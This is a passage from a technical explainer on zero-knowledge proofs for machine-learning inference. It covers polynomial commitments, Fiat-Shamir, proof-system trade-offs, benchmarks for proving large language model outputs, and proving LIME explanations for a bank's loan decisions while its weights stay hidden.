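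If the prover had written 3 × 4 = 13, the division would leave a remainder, and any polynomial the prover committed to as the quotient would pass the test at most at a few values of x. Even a grid with a million rows needs only one such test for each kind of constraint, and the prover can use another random number to combine the different kinds into a single equation.

### Committing to a polynomial

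At the end of each of these methods, the verifier needs the value of a secret polynomial at a random point, such as w(3, 2) = 9 in the sumcheck example. The bank cannot show the applicant the weights, and if it could just state the value, it could choose whichever number made the last check pass. A polynomial commitment solves this by making the prover fix the polynomial with a short string before it learns the random point, and later prove the polynomial's value at that point. The bank's published commitment to its weights can be a polynomial commitment.

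The most widely used scheme for models is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, who published it in 2010. It relies on polynomial division. If f(x) = x² + 1, then f(3) = 10, and f(x) − 10 = x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3), so dividing by x − 3 gives the quotient x + 3. If the prover claimed that f(3) was 12, x − 3 would not divide f(x) − 12 = x² − 11, and the prover would have no quotient to show.

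To keep the proof short, KZG tests this equation at a single point, τ, which nobody knows. Someone generates τ at random and publishes encodings of τ, τ², τ³ and so on as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can use these to compute an encoding of f(τ), but recovering τ from them is infeasible. The encoding of f(τ) is the commitment. To prove that f(3) = 10, the prover sends an encoding of the quotient's value at τ, and the verifier checks that

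f(τ) − 10 = (τ − 3) × q(τ).

It does so with a pairing, an operation that can multiply two encoded numbers without decoding them.

A prover who knew τ could prove false claims. If τ were 5, then f(τ) would be 26, and a prover who wanted to claim falsely that f(3) was 12 could calculate (26 − 12)/(5 − 3) = 7 and send an encoding of 7 as the quotient, and the equation would hold. KZG therefore needs a trusted setup, in which whoever generates τ must destroy it. The bank should not run the setup alone, since it could keep τ and forge any score. Usually, many people each contribute some randomness in a ceremony, and τ stays secret as long as at least one of them destroys their share. One such ceremony, for the Ethereum blockchain, ended in 2023 with more than 140,000 contributions.

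In the implementation by Liang and colleagues, the commitment to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns (16.8 million entries) is 48 bytes. A proof of one value is 1,184 bytes, and the verifier combines 25 pairings to check it. The public parameters take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

Hash-based schemes need no secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at many points and commits to the list of values with a Merkle tree. It must then show that the values come from a polynomial of low degree, which most systems do with a protocol named FRI. The prover repeatedly folds the polynomial in half by separating its even and odd powers and combining them with a random number. For example, with the random number 2 and y = x², 3 + 5x + 2x² + 7x³ becomes (3 + 2y) + 2 × (5 + 7y) = 13 + 16y. After enough folds, only a constant is left. The verifier opens a few places in the Merkle trees to check that each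 fold is consistent with the one before. One check might miss cheating, so the verifier makes dozens, and the Merkle paths for all of them make these proofs long.

### Adding zero knowledge

Sumcheck by itself hides nothing. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that the protocol reveals partial sums of the computation. In the example with four weights, an applicant who knows the inputs can divide the second message, 77 + 18b + b², by x(3, b) = 11 + b to get w(3, b) = 7 + b. The applicant can then combine this with the first message to work out all four weights.

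To prevent this, the prover masks its messages with random numbers. Before the first round, it commits to a random polynomial m(a, b) and announces the polynomial's sum, M. The verifier then picks a random number ρ, and the two parties run sumcheck on w × x + ρ × m, which should add up to 70 + ρM. The prover's messages now look random, but it is no easier than before to get a false total accepted.

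Revealing the value w(3, 2) = 9 would also leak information about the weights. To prevent this, the prover can add a term such as s × a × (a − 1), with a random s, to the weight polynomial. The term is zero when a is 0 or 1, so the weights stay the same, but it changes the value at a = 3. In a PLONKish grid, the prover can fill a few spare rows with random numbers for the same purpose. The commitments must also hide their contents.

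Developers can leave out masking, and some do. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people working on cryptocurrencies often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. The protocol of Liang and colleagues shows that a server ran a registered model correctly, but does not keep the model or the input confidential. A bank that wants to keep its weights secret therefore has to confirm that its proof system includes masking and has it switched on.

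### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be online to pick random numbers, and only that verifier has reason to be convinced. An auditor who saw a record of the exchange could suspect that the bank and the applicant had agreed on the random numbers beforehand.

In 1986, Fiat and Shamir removed the need for the verifier to send random numbers. Whenever the protocol calls for one, the prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result. The prover cannot choose its message to suit the random number, because changing the message changes the number. In Freivalds' test, a prover who knew that r would be (1, 10) could pass with the incorrect bottom row (53, 49) in B, because the errors cancel. But if r is a hash of B, inserting that row changes r, and the errors almost certainly no longer cancel.

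The hash has to cover the whole transcript. Liang and colleagues include the public statement, the commitments to the weights, and every earlier message and challenge. If the hash left out the claimed score, for example, a prover might be able to work out the challenges first and then pick a score to fit them.

The complete proof is now a single file that the bank can attach to a decision. An auditor, or anyone else with the public parameters, can check it months later without contacting the bank.

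Removing the verifier also gives a cheating prover unlimited attempts. In a live exchange, the verifier catches a prover who fails, but a prover working alone can discard bad hashes and try again. A graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so an error rate of one in two billion is far too high. Systems with 31-bit fields therefore draw their random numbers from a much larger extension of the field.

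The security argument treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. Cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure under this assumption but fail with every real hash function. Most cryptographers still accept the assumption for standard protocols with a good hash function.

### Choosing a proof system

Developers combine these parts in different ways, and four families of proof systems matter most for machine learning. The sizes and times below are typical ranges and vary with the circuit and security level.

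| Family | Setup | Proof size | Verification | Resists quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Trusted, and new for each circuit | 128 to 192 bytes | A few milliseconds | No |
| Halo2 with KZG | Trusted, but reusable for any circuit up to a maximum size | Several to tens of kilobytes | Milliseconds | No |
| Sumcheck-based | Depends on the commitment scheme | Often tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Milliseconds to seconds | Only with a suitable commitment scheme |
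| STARKs | No secret needed | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Probably |

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has the smallest proofs, each three points on an elliptic curve. It works on R1CS constraints. Its setup fixes the random test point in advance, in encoded form, for one circuit, so the bank needs a new setup if it adds a layer or changes a quantisation scale. This is a serious drawback for a model that changes every few months.

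Halo2 avoids that problem because one ceremony serves many circuits. Its original version, from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash, used a commitment scheme with no trusted setup. Other developers later added KZG for shorter proofs and faster checking. The verifier still needs a new verifying key when the circuit changes, but anyone can compute the key from the circuit and the public parameters, without trusting the bank.

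Sumcheck-based systems suit large networks because they handle matrix products efficiently. Provers built for language models, such as zkGPT, use them. Sumcheck itself does not assume that any computational problem is hard, so the security of these systems against a quantum computer depends on the commitments and hashes added to it.

STARKs, which Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rely only on hash functions, but their proofs are longer. If the bank makes 1,000 decisions a day, a year of Groth16 proofs at 128 bytes each takes up about 47 megabytes, while a year of STARKs at 100 kilobytes each takes up 36.5 gigabytes. Even 36.5 gigabytes is cheap to store, so proof size matters less to a bank or its auditor than to someone checking proofs on a blockchain, where every byte costs money.

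A large quantum computer could recover τ from the published parameters of a KZG or Groth16 setup, and anyone who had τ could forge proofs. An old proof in the bank's archive would then be convincing only if the auditor could show that it predated such computers, for instance with a trusted timestamp. Old Groth16 proofs would still keep the model's weights hidden, because Groth16's zero-knowledge property does not depend on any problem being hard. A hash-based system is safer for records that must remain convincing for decades.

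Developers can also combine two families by first making a long STARK or sumcheck proof, which is quicker to produce, and then using Groth16 to prove that they checked it. The verifier receives only the short Groth16 proof, but the combination still needs Groth16's trusted setup and is still vulnerable to quantum computers. If the developers design the Groth16 circuit to check any proof of the first kind, the circuit does not depend on the model, so the bank can update its model without another setup ceremony.

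## How large a model can have its outputs proved, and at what cost?

In November 2026, Anthropic released a system that can prove outputs of a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Five years earlier, 15 million parameters counted as large in this field.

Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. The usual measure is prover overhead, the computation needed to make a proof divided by the computation needed to run the model normally. For Anthropic's system it is about 70 to 95. General-purpose provers, which can handle any program, have an overhead of ten thousand to a million, according to Ron Rothblum on the blog of the proving company Succinct. Systems for neural networks have lower overhead mainly because they exploit the regular structure of matrix products.

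### From decision trees to language models

Proving the outputs of small models has been practical for years. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang, Fang and colleagues proved how accurately a decision tree with 1,029 nodes classified 5,000 records. The proof took 250 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per record. Proving each loan applicant's result separately would take longer per record, since records in a batch share some of the work, but a bank that uses a decision tree could probably prove all its decisions on an ordinary server.

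*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) proved one prediction by the image classifier VGG-16 in 88.3 seconds, with a proof of 341 kilobytes. Earlier systems wrote out the multiplications in a convolution, the step that slides a small grid of weights across an image. zkCNN checks the whole convolution with a specialised sumcheck, which adds much less work.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Its lookup argument splits into pieces that thousands of GPU cores can process at once. It also keeps the softmax tables small by splitting exponents into digits, as zkLLMPoT later did.

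In 2025, Qu and colleagues' zkGPT proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than the ZKML compiler. They merged constraints and rearranged the circuit so that more of it could run in parallel. The zkPyTorch compiler, also from 2025, combines quantisation suited to finite fields with a prover based on GKR. Its developers report proving times of 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 and 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on a single processor core. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview of published benchmarks, the zkPyTorch preprint does not describe the experimental setup, so the Llama figure is hard to compare with others.

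Several systems from 2026 changed how the prover organises its work:

- *DeepProve* uses sumcheck for the matrix products and GKR for the sums of fractions in its lookup arguments. The prover therefore does not have to commit to every intermediate fraction. It covers GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from the input text to the choice of the next token. Its developers describe proving time as "sublinear" in model size. That probably refers to the number of multiplications, because a prover for an ordinary model has to read every weight.
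- NanoZK, by Zhaohui Wang, makes a separate proof for each layer. The verifier has to check that the output of one layer is the input of the next, which commitments to the values in between make possible. Several machines can then prove different layers at the same time, and none needs enough memory for the whole circuit.
- OpenLLM assembles a proof from reusable components, one for each basic operation, so its developers do not have to design a new circuit for every model.

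Another approach is recursion, in which one proof shows that the prover has checked other proofs. Yunxiao Wang used it in 2025 in a framework that supports DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The final proof stays the same size however many layers the model has, but the prover's work grows with the model, because the prover has to prove every layer and then prove that it checked those proofs.

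In August 2026 Attestable, an Israeli security company, announced what it called alpha results of 53 to 77 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, and the company has published tests on models as large as Gemma 4 31B. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, followed in November.

| Date | System and model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | What one proof covers |
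|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Zhang, Fang and colleagues, decision tree | 1,029 nodes | CPU | 250 s | 15.8 s | 287 KB | Accuracy on 5,000 records |
| 2021 | zkCNN, VGG-16 | 15 million | CPU | 88.3 s | 0.06 s | 341 KB | One image |
| 2024 | zkLLM, 13B language model | 13 billion | One GPU | Under 15 min | A few seconds | Under 200 KB | One run of the model |
| 2025 | zkGPT, GPT-2 | About 120 million | CPU | Under 25 s | – | – | One run of the model |
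| 2025 | zkPyTorch, Llama 3 | 8 billion | One CPU core | 150 s | – | – | One token |
| By Nov 2026 | VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | One DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | 17.7 hours | 93.6 GB | One run on 1,000 tokens |
| Nov 2026 | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, one request | 400 billion | One H100 | 58 s | 17 s | 19 MB | One run on 1,024 tokens |
| Nov 2026 | FlashProve, same model, 24 requests | 400 billion | One H100 | 223 s for all 24 | 17 s each | 19 MB each | One run on 1,024 tokens |

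### How FlashProve handles 400 billion parameters

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model they asked for. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply before it reaches the user. Anthropic's researchers built the system with cryptographers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others. They tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, using a public version with 4-bit weights that they converted to integer arithmetic.

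The provider first encodes the weights and commits to them, which takes about 39 minutes according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese account of the technical report. The provider keeps about 2.15 gigabytes of supporting data, and each client downloads about 6 megabytes once. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so the setup time averages about 0.00015 seconds per request.

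To prove a reply, the provider records the matrix products, roundings and non-linear steps that produced it, then proves that they follow the model's rules and use the committed weights. FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions, as STARKs do. Anthropic therefore expects them to resist quantum computers (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

Maverick's size is less of an obstacle because it is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its weights for every token. Many of Maverick's layers instead contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called the router scores these experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. One additional expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters.

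FlashProve records and proves only the experts that ran, so the prover's work depends mainly on the 17 billion active parameters. It must also prove that the router picked the right expert. Otherwise a provider could try different experts until one gave the answer it wanted, and the weights would still match the commitment. A circuit can check the choice with range checks, as it does for other comparisons. FlashProve keeps the choice secret because a list of which expert handled which token would reveal something about the router's weights.

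The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, far more than an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time.

### Why the proofs come later, in batches

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, in a stage called decoding, because each new token depends on those before it. Reading the prompt, called prefill, is much faster per token because the whole text is available from the start and the GPU can process all its tokens together.

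Once the reply is finished, the prover can process the prompt and reply together as one known text, the same way it would process a prompt. FlashProve therefore lets the server answer at normal speed. Separate hardware later reruns the model on the recorded conversation and makes the proof.

Waiting also lets the prover collect requests into batches, which can share the checks on the committed weights. A single proof takes 58 seconds, while 24 together take 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. Each batch therefore seems to involve about 51 seconds of shared work, plus 7 seconds per request, so most of the saving comes from the first few requests added to a batch. With 64 requests, the largest batch, Razzaq's throughput figure works out at 8.3 seconds each, but the developers warn that batches of this size are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

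The drawback is that the user reads the reply before anyone can check it. If an attacker has inserted malicious code, the user may run it before the proof exposes the change. If the reply leaks confidential information, a later proof cannot undo the leak.

### What the 110 tokens per second count

Anthropic's headline speed is about 110 tokens per second on one H100, calculated as 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each divided by 223 seconds. This counts every token in every request, but the proofs in the main test did not check most of those tokens as outputs.

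In that test, each proof checked only the first output token, showing that the committed model assigned it the highest score given the prompt. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checked 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or 9.3 GPU-seconds per token.

The researchers also ran a version that checks every token of the reply. 智东西 reports that it took no measurably longer and checked 39.1 reply tokens per second, or 0.026 GPU-seconds per token. Over a batch of about 223 seconds, that rate implies roughly 360 reply tokens per request, with the prompt taking up most of the remaining space.

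Proving a whole reply takes little more work than proving its final token, because that token depends on all the text before it. The prover must already run the earlier tokens through nearly the entire model. Proving those tokens as outputs too mostly adds the last step, in which the model scores the possible next tokens at each position.

| What the proof checks | Output tokens checked per second | GPU-seconds per checked token | Cost per million checked tokens, at $3 per GPU-hour |
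|---|---|---|---|
| First reply token only | 0.11 | 9.3 | About $7,700 |
| Every reply token | 39.1 | 0.026 | About $21 |

The $3 price is an assumption and excludes the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of host memory that the prover also needs. The 360-fold difference between the rows does not depend on that price. The second row gives FlashProve's cost per proved word. Anyone who receives these proofs should check that they cover the whole reply.

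The overhead of 70 to 95 is relative to prefill alone. The researchers compared FlashProve with vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, which ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took 72 times as long as vLLM's prefill for the same 24 requests, and 94 times as long as prefill at the heaviest load they tested. Normal serving also includes decoding, which takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the overhead relative to producing a full reply should be lower, though the published comparison does not measure it.

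Suppose the bank uses a model of this size to write 1,000 refusal letters a day, each short enough to fit in the window with its prompt. Proving the letters in batches would take about 2.6 GPU-hours a day, or $8 at the same assumed price. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes a day, nearly 7 terabytes a year. An applicant could check the proof for one letter in 17 seconds using 24 processor threads, or in 21 seconds using one. Since extra threads help little, an auditor with many proofs would do better to check several at once.

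### Context, rounding and sampling

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 English words), including the prompt. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands or millions. A loan application might fit within FlashProve's limit, but a long contract or a day's conversation would not.

This limit affects one of Anthropic's own proposed uses, in which a software company would prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. At 39.1 tokens per second, the proofs would take about seven hours on one H100. But they would cover about 2,750 separate attempts of about 360 tokens each, so the model could read only a short piece of code in each attempt.

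Rounding can also make the served output differ from the proved one, because FlashProve proves what the integer version of the model would choose, while most servers use floating-point arithmetic. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model told the user to boil something for seven minutes, and the integer model chose eight. A client who finds such a mismatch has to work out whether an attacker or rounding caused it. An attacker could also try to hide small changes among the harmless mismatches. Serving the integer model avoids this problem too.

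Most chat services also choose tokens partly at random to vary their replies. FlashProve can only confirm that a token had the highest score. If the server picked the token with the second-highest score, the reply will not match even when both versions of the model agree on every score. To prove such a choice, the circuit would have to include the sampling rule and a source of randomness that the provider could not manipulate.

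### What Lean verified

Anthropic's team also wrote the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster verifier, written in C++, is meant for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

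The Lean proofs do not cover the fast GPU and CPU code. AI wrote that code from the Lean description, and nobody has proved that the code matches the description. Someone also has to read the Lean theorems to check that they match the paper's intended claims.

An error in the prover could make it fail on honest replies or leak information about the weights, but it could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement. An error in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false statement, so an auditor in a serious dispute should rerun the check with the Lean version.

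The formal proof of zero knowledge covers requests that the prover handles one at a time. It does not yet cover batches, which the prover needs to reach 110 tokens per second. A provider that wants the proved guarantee of secrecy is therefore limited to about 17 tokens per second, and the guarantee covers the protocol but not the code.

### Why the benchmarks are hard to compare

VerInf, an earlier open-source system, proved the same model as FlashProve on almost the same number of tokens. It took 14.3 hours, nearly 900 times as long as a single FlashProve proof. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine whose memory is about a twelfth as fast as an H100's, so part of the difference comes from the hardware.

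Proof sizes make a better comparison because they do not depend on the machine. VerInf's proof is 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times as large as FlashProve's. An applicant could not realistically download a proof that large. Checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, longer than making it.

Parameter counts can mislead too. FlashProve's model has 30 times as many parameters as zkLLM's, but only 17 billion of them are active for each token, against 13 billion for zkLLM, so the arithmetic per token is similar. FlashProve's improvement over zkLLM is mostly in speed, and a dense 400-billion-parameter model would be far harder to prove. The same model name can also refer to different sizes, as with the VGG-16 in the zkCNN benchmark, which is a version for small images with 15 million parameters rather than the original's 138 million.

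Proving speed depends on the length of the text because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. When a text becomes ten times as long, attention involves about a hundred times as many comparisons, while the rest of the model does ten times as much work. A speed in tokens per second measured at 1,024 tokens therefore does not hold at 100,000. Short texts can also have low speeds, because the prover spreads its fixed work over fewer tokens.

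Precision also affects benchmark results, since coarser rounding allows smaller lookup tables. A benchmark should therefore report the quantised model's accuracy and, ideally, how often it agrees with the deployed version.

Systems that do not hide the weights, such as Liang and colleagues' protocol, avoid the extra computation needed for masking, so a bank with a confidential model can't use their speeds as an estimate. Smaller proofs can also be less secure in the long term. zkLLM's proofs are about a hundredth the size of FlashProve's, but they rely on elliptic curves and so would not be secure against a quantum computer.

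### What is still too slow

Zero-knowledge proofs are now feasible for large language models when the texts are short. One GPU can prove a reply from a 400-billion-parameter model in under a minute, and an ordinary computer can check the proof in about 20 seconds. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as infeasible for these models.

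These proofs are too slow for live use. A user who wanted a proof before reading a reply would wait 58 seconds for the provider to make it and 17 seconds to check it. If the reply were proved in a batch of 24, the wait would be four minutes. An AI agent that had to verify each model output before taking its next step would need over two hours for 100 steps. Faster hardware or several GPUs per proof might shorten these waits, but a chat service needs to begin its answer within a second or two.

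Proving all the traffic of a large service also takes too much computation for most purposes. At the measured overhead, a provider would need 72 to 94 GPUs making proofs for every GPU doing prefill. It could instead prove a random 1% of requests, which would take about as much GPU time as the prefill for all of them. A provider that swapped models on every request would soon be caught, but one that did so only for a single customer probably would not. Some methods need less computation because they avoid full proofs, but they give weaker guarantees or require more trust in hardware.

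Proving an explanation takes far more computation than proving a single output, since methods such as LIME run the model many times to explain one prediction. Proofs of training also take far more, since they have to cover many passes over the data. Both remain much more practical for small models than for large ones.

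## How can an explanation be proved correct while the weights stay hidden?

A bank can prove an explanation correct by putting the explanation method into the circuit along with the model. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof, which does this for LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions. A refused applicant receives the decision, a short list of the features that mattered most, and one proof that both came from the committed model.

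A fixed model gives one score for each application, but LIME uses random samples and has several adjustable settings, so it can produce many different explanations for the same refusal, all correctly computed. The protocol therefore has to check the bank's arithmetic and also prevent the bank from choosing the random samples or the settings.

### How LIME explains one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method designed to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME fits a linear model that imitates the classifier near one input, and the linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

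Suppose a secret model computes the score a² + 5b from two features, a and b. For an applicant with a = 4, a small increase in a raises the score by about eight times that increase. Near this applicant, the model therefore behaves like 8a + 5b plus a constant, and LIME would rank a above b. Near an applicant with a = 1, the model behaves like 2a + 5b plus a constant, and LIME would rank b first.

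In the version that Yadav and colleagues prove, LIME explains the model's answer f(x) for an input x in five steps:

1. Draw n random points near x, called z₁ to zₙ. These are imaginary applicants who differ slightly from the real one.
2. Run the model on each point to get f(z₁) to f(zₙ).
3. Give each point a weight πᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/σ²), where dᵢ is its distance from x and σ is a setting called the bandwidth. A point at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a point twice as far away gets 0.02.
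4. Find the coefficients w that minimise (1/2n) Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|.
5. Report the K coefficients with the largest absolute values, and the features they belong to.

The first part of the formula in step 4 measures how poorly the linear model approximates the real one. The second part, the LASSO penalty, adds an amount proportional to the size of each coefficient. It pushes unimportant coefficients to exactly 0, which keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty only to select K features, then fit those again without it. Yadav and colleagues skip the second fit, so their coefficients are somewhat smaller.

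Explaining a prediction takes little computing when no proof is needed. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction in under three seconds on a laptop. The model was a random forest, which combined the outputs of 1,000 decision trees.

### What a dishonest bank could choose

Suppose the bank's model relies on postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity, and the bank wants to keep postcode out of the explanation.

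The bank could cheat by choosing which samples to use. If postcode drops out of the top five features for one set of samples in a hundred, the bank needs about 100 tries to find such a set, and it can carry out every later step honestly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME even when nobody is cheating.

It could also swap models, and run one that ignores postcode on the samples.

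LIME's explanations also depend on its settings. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. With a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave the two real features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished, although x₂ matters as much as x₁. Their version of LIME sorts each feature into bins before fitting, and the number of bins is another setting. In one example in their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to 0.

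ExpProof's circuit has no bins, so a bank could not copy these two tricks directly. It could still set the bandwidth to control how much distant points count, or raise the penalty α until a coefficient it wants to hide becomes zero. If nobody checks the last two steps, it can make up the coefficients.

Fixing the settings in advance removes much of this freedom, because a bandwidth that hides postcode for one applicant may expose it for another. In ExpProof, the type of sampling, the bandwidth and the penalty are public. A regulator should still examine them, since before publishing them the bank could have searched for settings that hide postcode from most applicants.

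### Samples that neither side controls

The bank cannot choose the samples alone, for the reason above. Letting the applicant choose them would be no better, because an applicant could look for samples that made the bank look bad. Yadav and colleagues have each side contribute a random number:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it, alongside the commitment to its weights.
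2. The applicant sends a random number of their own with the application.
3. The bank adds the two numbers in the finite field. The sum is the key that determines all the samples.

In the integers modulo 97, if the bank's number is 40 and the applicant's is 80, the key is 40 + 80 − 97 = 23. A bank that saw the 80 first could get any key it wanted by choosing its own number accordingly. The commitment prevents this because the bank has to fix the 40 in advance. The applicant can't control the key either, because the commitment hides the 40.

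This works only if the bank can't predict the applicant's number. If the applicant applies through the bank's own website and the website's code generates the number, the bank controls both halves of the key. Retries are another weak point. A bank that disliked the samples could report a technical fault and ask the applicant to apply again, and an applicant could resubmit until an explanation looked discriminatory. Limiting each application to one random number, and requiring the applicant to reuse it after any fault, would stop both.

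The bank turns the key into samples with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits. Poseidon needs a few hundred constraints per hash because it uses additions and multiplications in the field, while SHA-256 works on individual bits and needs tens of thousands. The bank hashes the key together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and cuts each output into short pieces. If each piece has 10 bits, a 250-bit output supplies 25. An application with 23 features and 300 samples then needs 6,900 pieces, or 276 hashes.

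Each piece is a random whole number from 0 to 1,023. The bank can subtract 512 to centre it on zero, scale the result and add it to one of the applicant's features. This gives uniform samples, which spread evenly over a box around the applicant. For Gaussian samples, which follow a bell curve, the circuit looks up each piece in a table. For example, a piece 84% of the way up the range becomes a shift of one standard deviation above the applicant's value.

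### What the circuit checks

The public part of the statement consists of the application, the decision, the reported features with their coefficients, the applicant's random number, the settings and the two commitments. Everything else belongs to the witness. The circuit then checks that:

- the secret weights and the bank's random number match their commitments;
- the model with these weights gives the stated decision for the application;
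- the samples come from Poseidon with the right key;
- the model with the same weights gives the recorded answer for every sample;
- the weight πᵢ of each sample is right, according to a lookup table for the exponential;
- the coefficients are close to the best possible fit;
- the reported features are the ones with the largest coefficients.

With 300 samples, the circuit contains 301 runs of the model, all using the same weights, so the bank cannot use one model for the decision and another for the explanation. Yadav and colleagues put everything into a single Halo2 proof built with the ezkl library.

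The prover supplies the coefficients in sorted order, and the circuit checks that each reported value is in the right place in the sorted list and belongs to the feature named. The applicant learns only the top coefficients.

The samples and the model's outputs for them stay secret too. If the bank revealed them, every explanation would give a competitor 300 labelled examples for training a copy of the model.

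### Checking the fit by its duality gap

The circuit could check the coefficients by fitting the linear model again, but it would have to include enough passes over the data for the slowest case. This is because a circuit has a fixed size, while a LASSO solver repeats its passes until further ones make little difference to the answer. The circuit also cannot require the bank's coefficients to equal the exact optimum, because they are rounded and the exact optimum usually is not.

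Yadav and colleagues let the bank solve the problem outside the circuit and then prove that no other answer could be much better. For this they use the duality gap, a standard tool of optimisation. Write yᵢ for the model's answer on sample i. If the samples have unequal weights, multiply both yᵢ and zᵢ by √πᵢ first. Leaving aside a constant term, the quantity to minimise is

P(w) = (1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|.

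The prover also supplies a number vᵢ for each sample, and the circuit computes

D(v) = −(n/2) Σ vᵢ² + Σ vᵢyᵢ.

The only condition on v is that, for each feature, the sum over all samples i of vᵢ times that feature's value in sample i lies between −α and α. Any v that meets this condition is called dual feasible, and D(v) is then at most P(w) for every w.

To see why, let rᵢ = yᵢ − w·zᵢ be the linear model's error on sample i. Then Σ vᵢyᵢ splits into Σ vᵢrᵢ and Σ vᵢ(w·zᵢ). The condition on v keeps the second sum at or below α Σ |wⱼ|. Since (rᵢ − nvᵢ)² is never negative, vᵢrᵢ − (n/2)vᵢ² is at most rᵢ²/2n. Summing this inequality over all samples and adding the bound on the second sum gives D(v) ≤ P(w).

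No set of coefficients can therefore give a value below D(v). If the bank's coefficients give a value within 0.001 of D(v), that value is also within 0.001 of the best possible one. The circuit checks that the difference P(w) − D(v), called the duality gap, is no larger than a public tolerance, ε.

An example with one feature and two samples is small enough to work by hand. Let z = (1, −1), y = (1, −1) and α = 0.25, with equal weights. The linear model has a single coefficient, w, and

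P(w) = ½(w − 1)² + 0.25|w|.

The minimum is at w = 0.75, where P = 0.03125 + 0.1875 = 0.21875. Without the penalty the best coefficient would be 1, and with a penalty of 1 or more it would be 0.

The prover supplies v = (0.125, −0.125). This v is feasible because 0.125 × 1 + (−0.125) × (−1) = 0.25, which equals the limit. It gives D = −0.03125 + 0.25 = 0.21875, so the floor equals the minimum.

Suppose the bank has rounded its coefficient to 0.8. Then P(0.8) = 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22 and the gap is 0.00125, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, so the claim passes. Suppose instead that the bank claims w = 0, meaning that the feature played no part in the decision. Then P(0) = 0.5 and the gap is 0.28125, so the claim fails. Choosing a different v would not help the bank, because no feasible v gives a floor above 0.21875.

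An honest bank can find a good v without knowing the exact optimum. At w = 0.8 the errors are 0.2 and −0.2. Scaling them down until they just meet the limit gives (0.125, −0.125) again. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, this shortcut gave a small enough gap. If it failed, the bank could search for a better v with ordinary optimisation software, without adding to the verifier's work. If rounding alone kept the gap above the tolerance, the bank could carry more digits.

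The check needs roughly as much arithmetic as one pass of a solver. With 300 samples and 23 features, that is about 14,000 multiplications plus one or two range checks per feature.

The tolerance leaves the bank some room to cheat. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any coefficient from about 0.61 to 0.89, and a tolerance of 0.001 allows 0.71 to 0.79. Yadav and colleagues used 0.001, and argue that the applicant or a regulator should set the tolerance, since a bank could make it as large as it liked.

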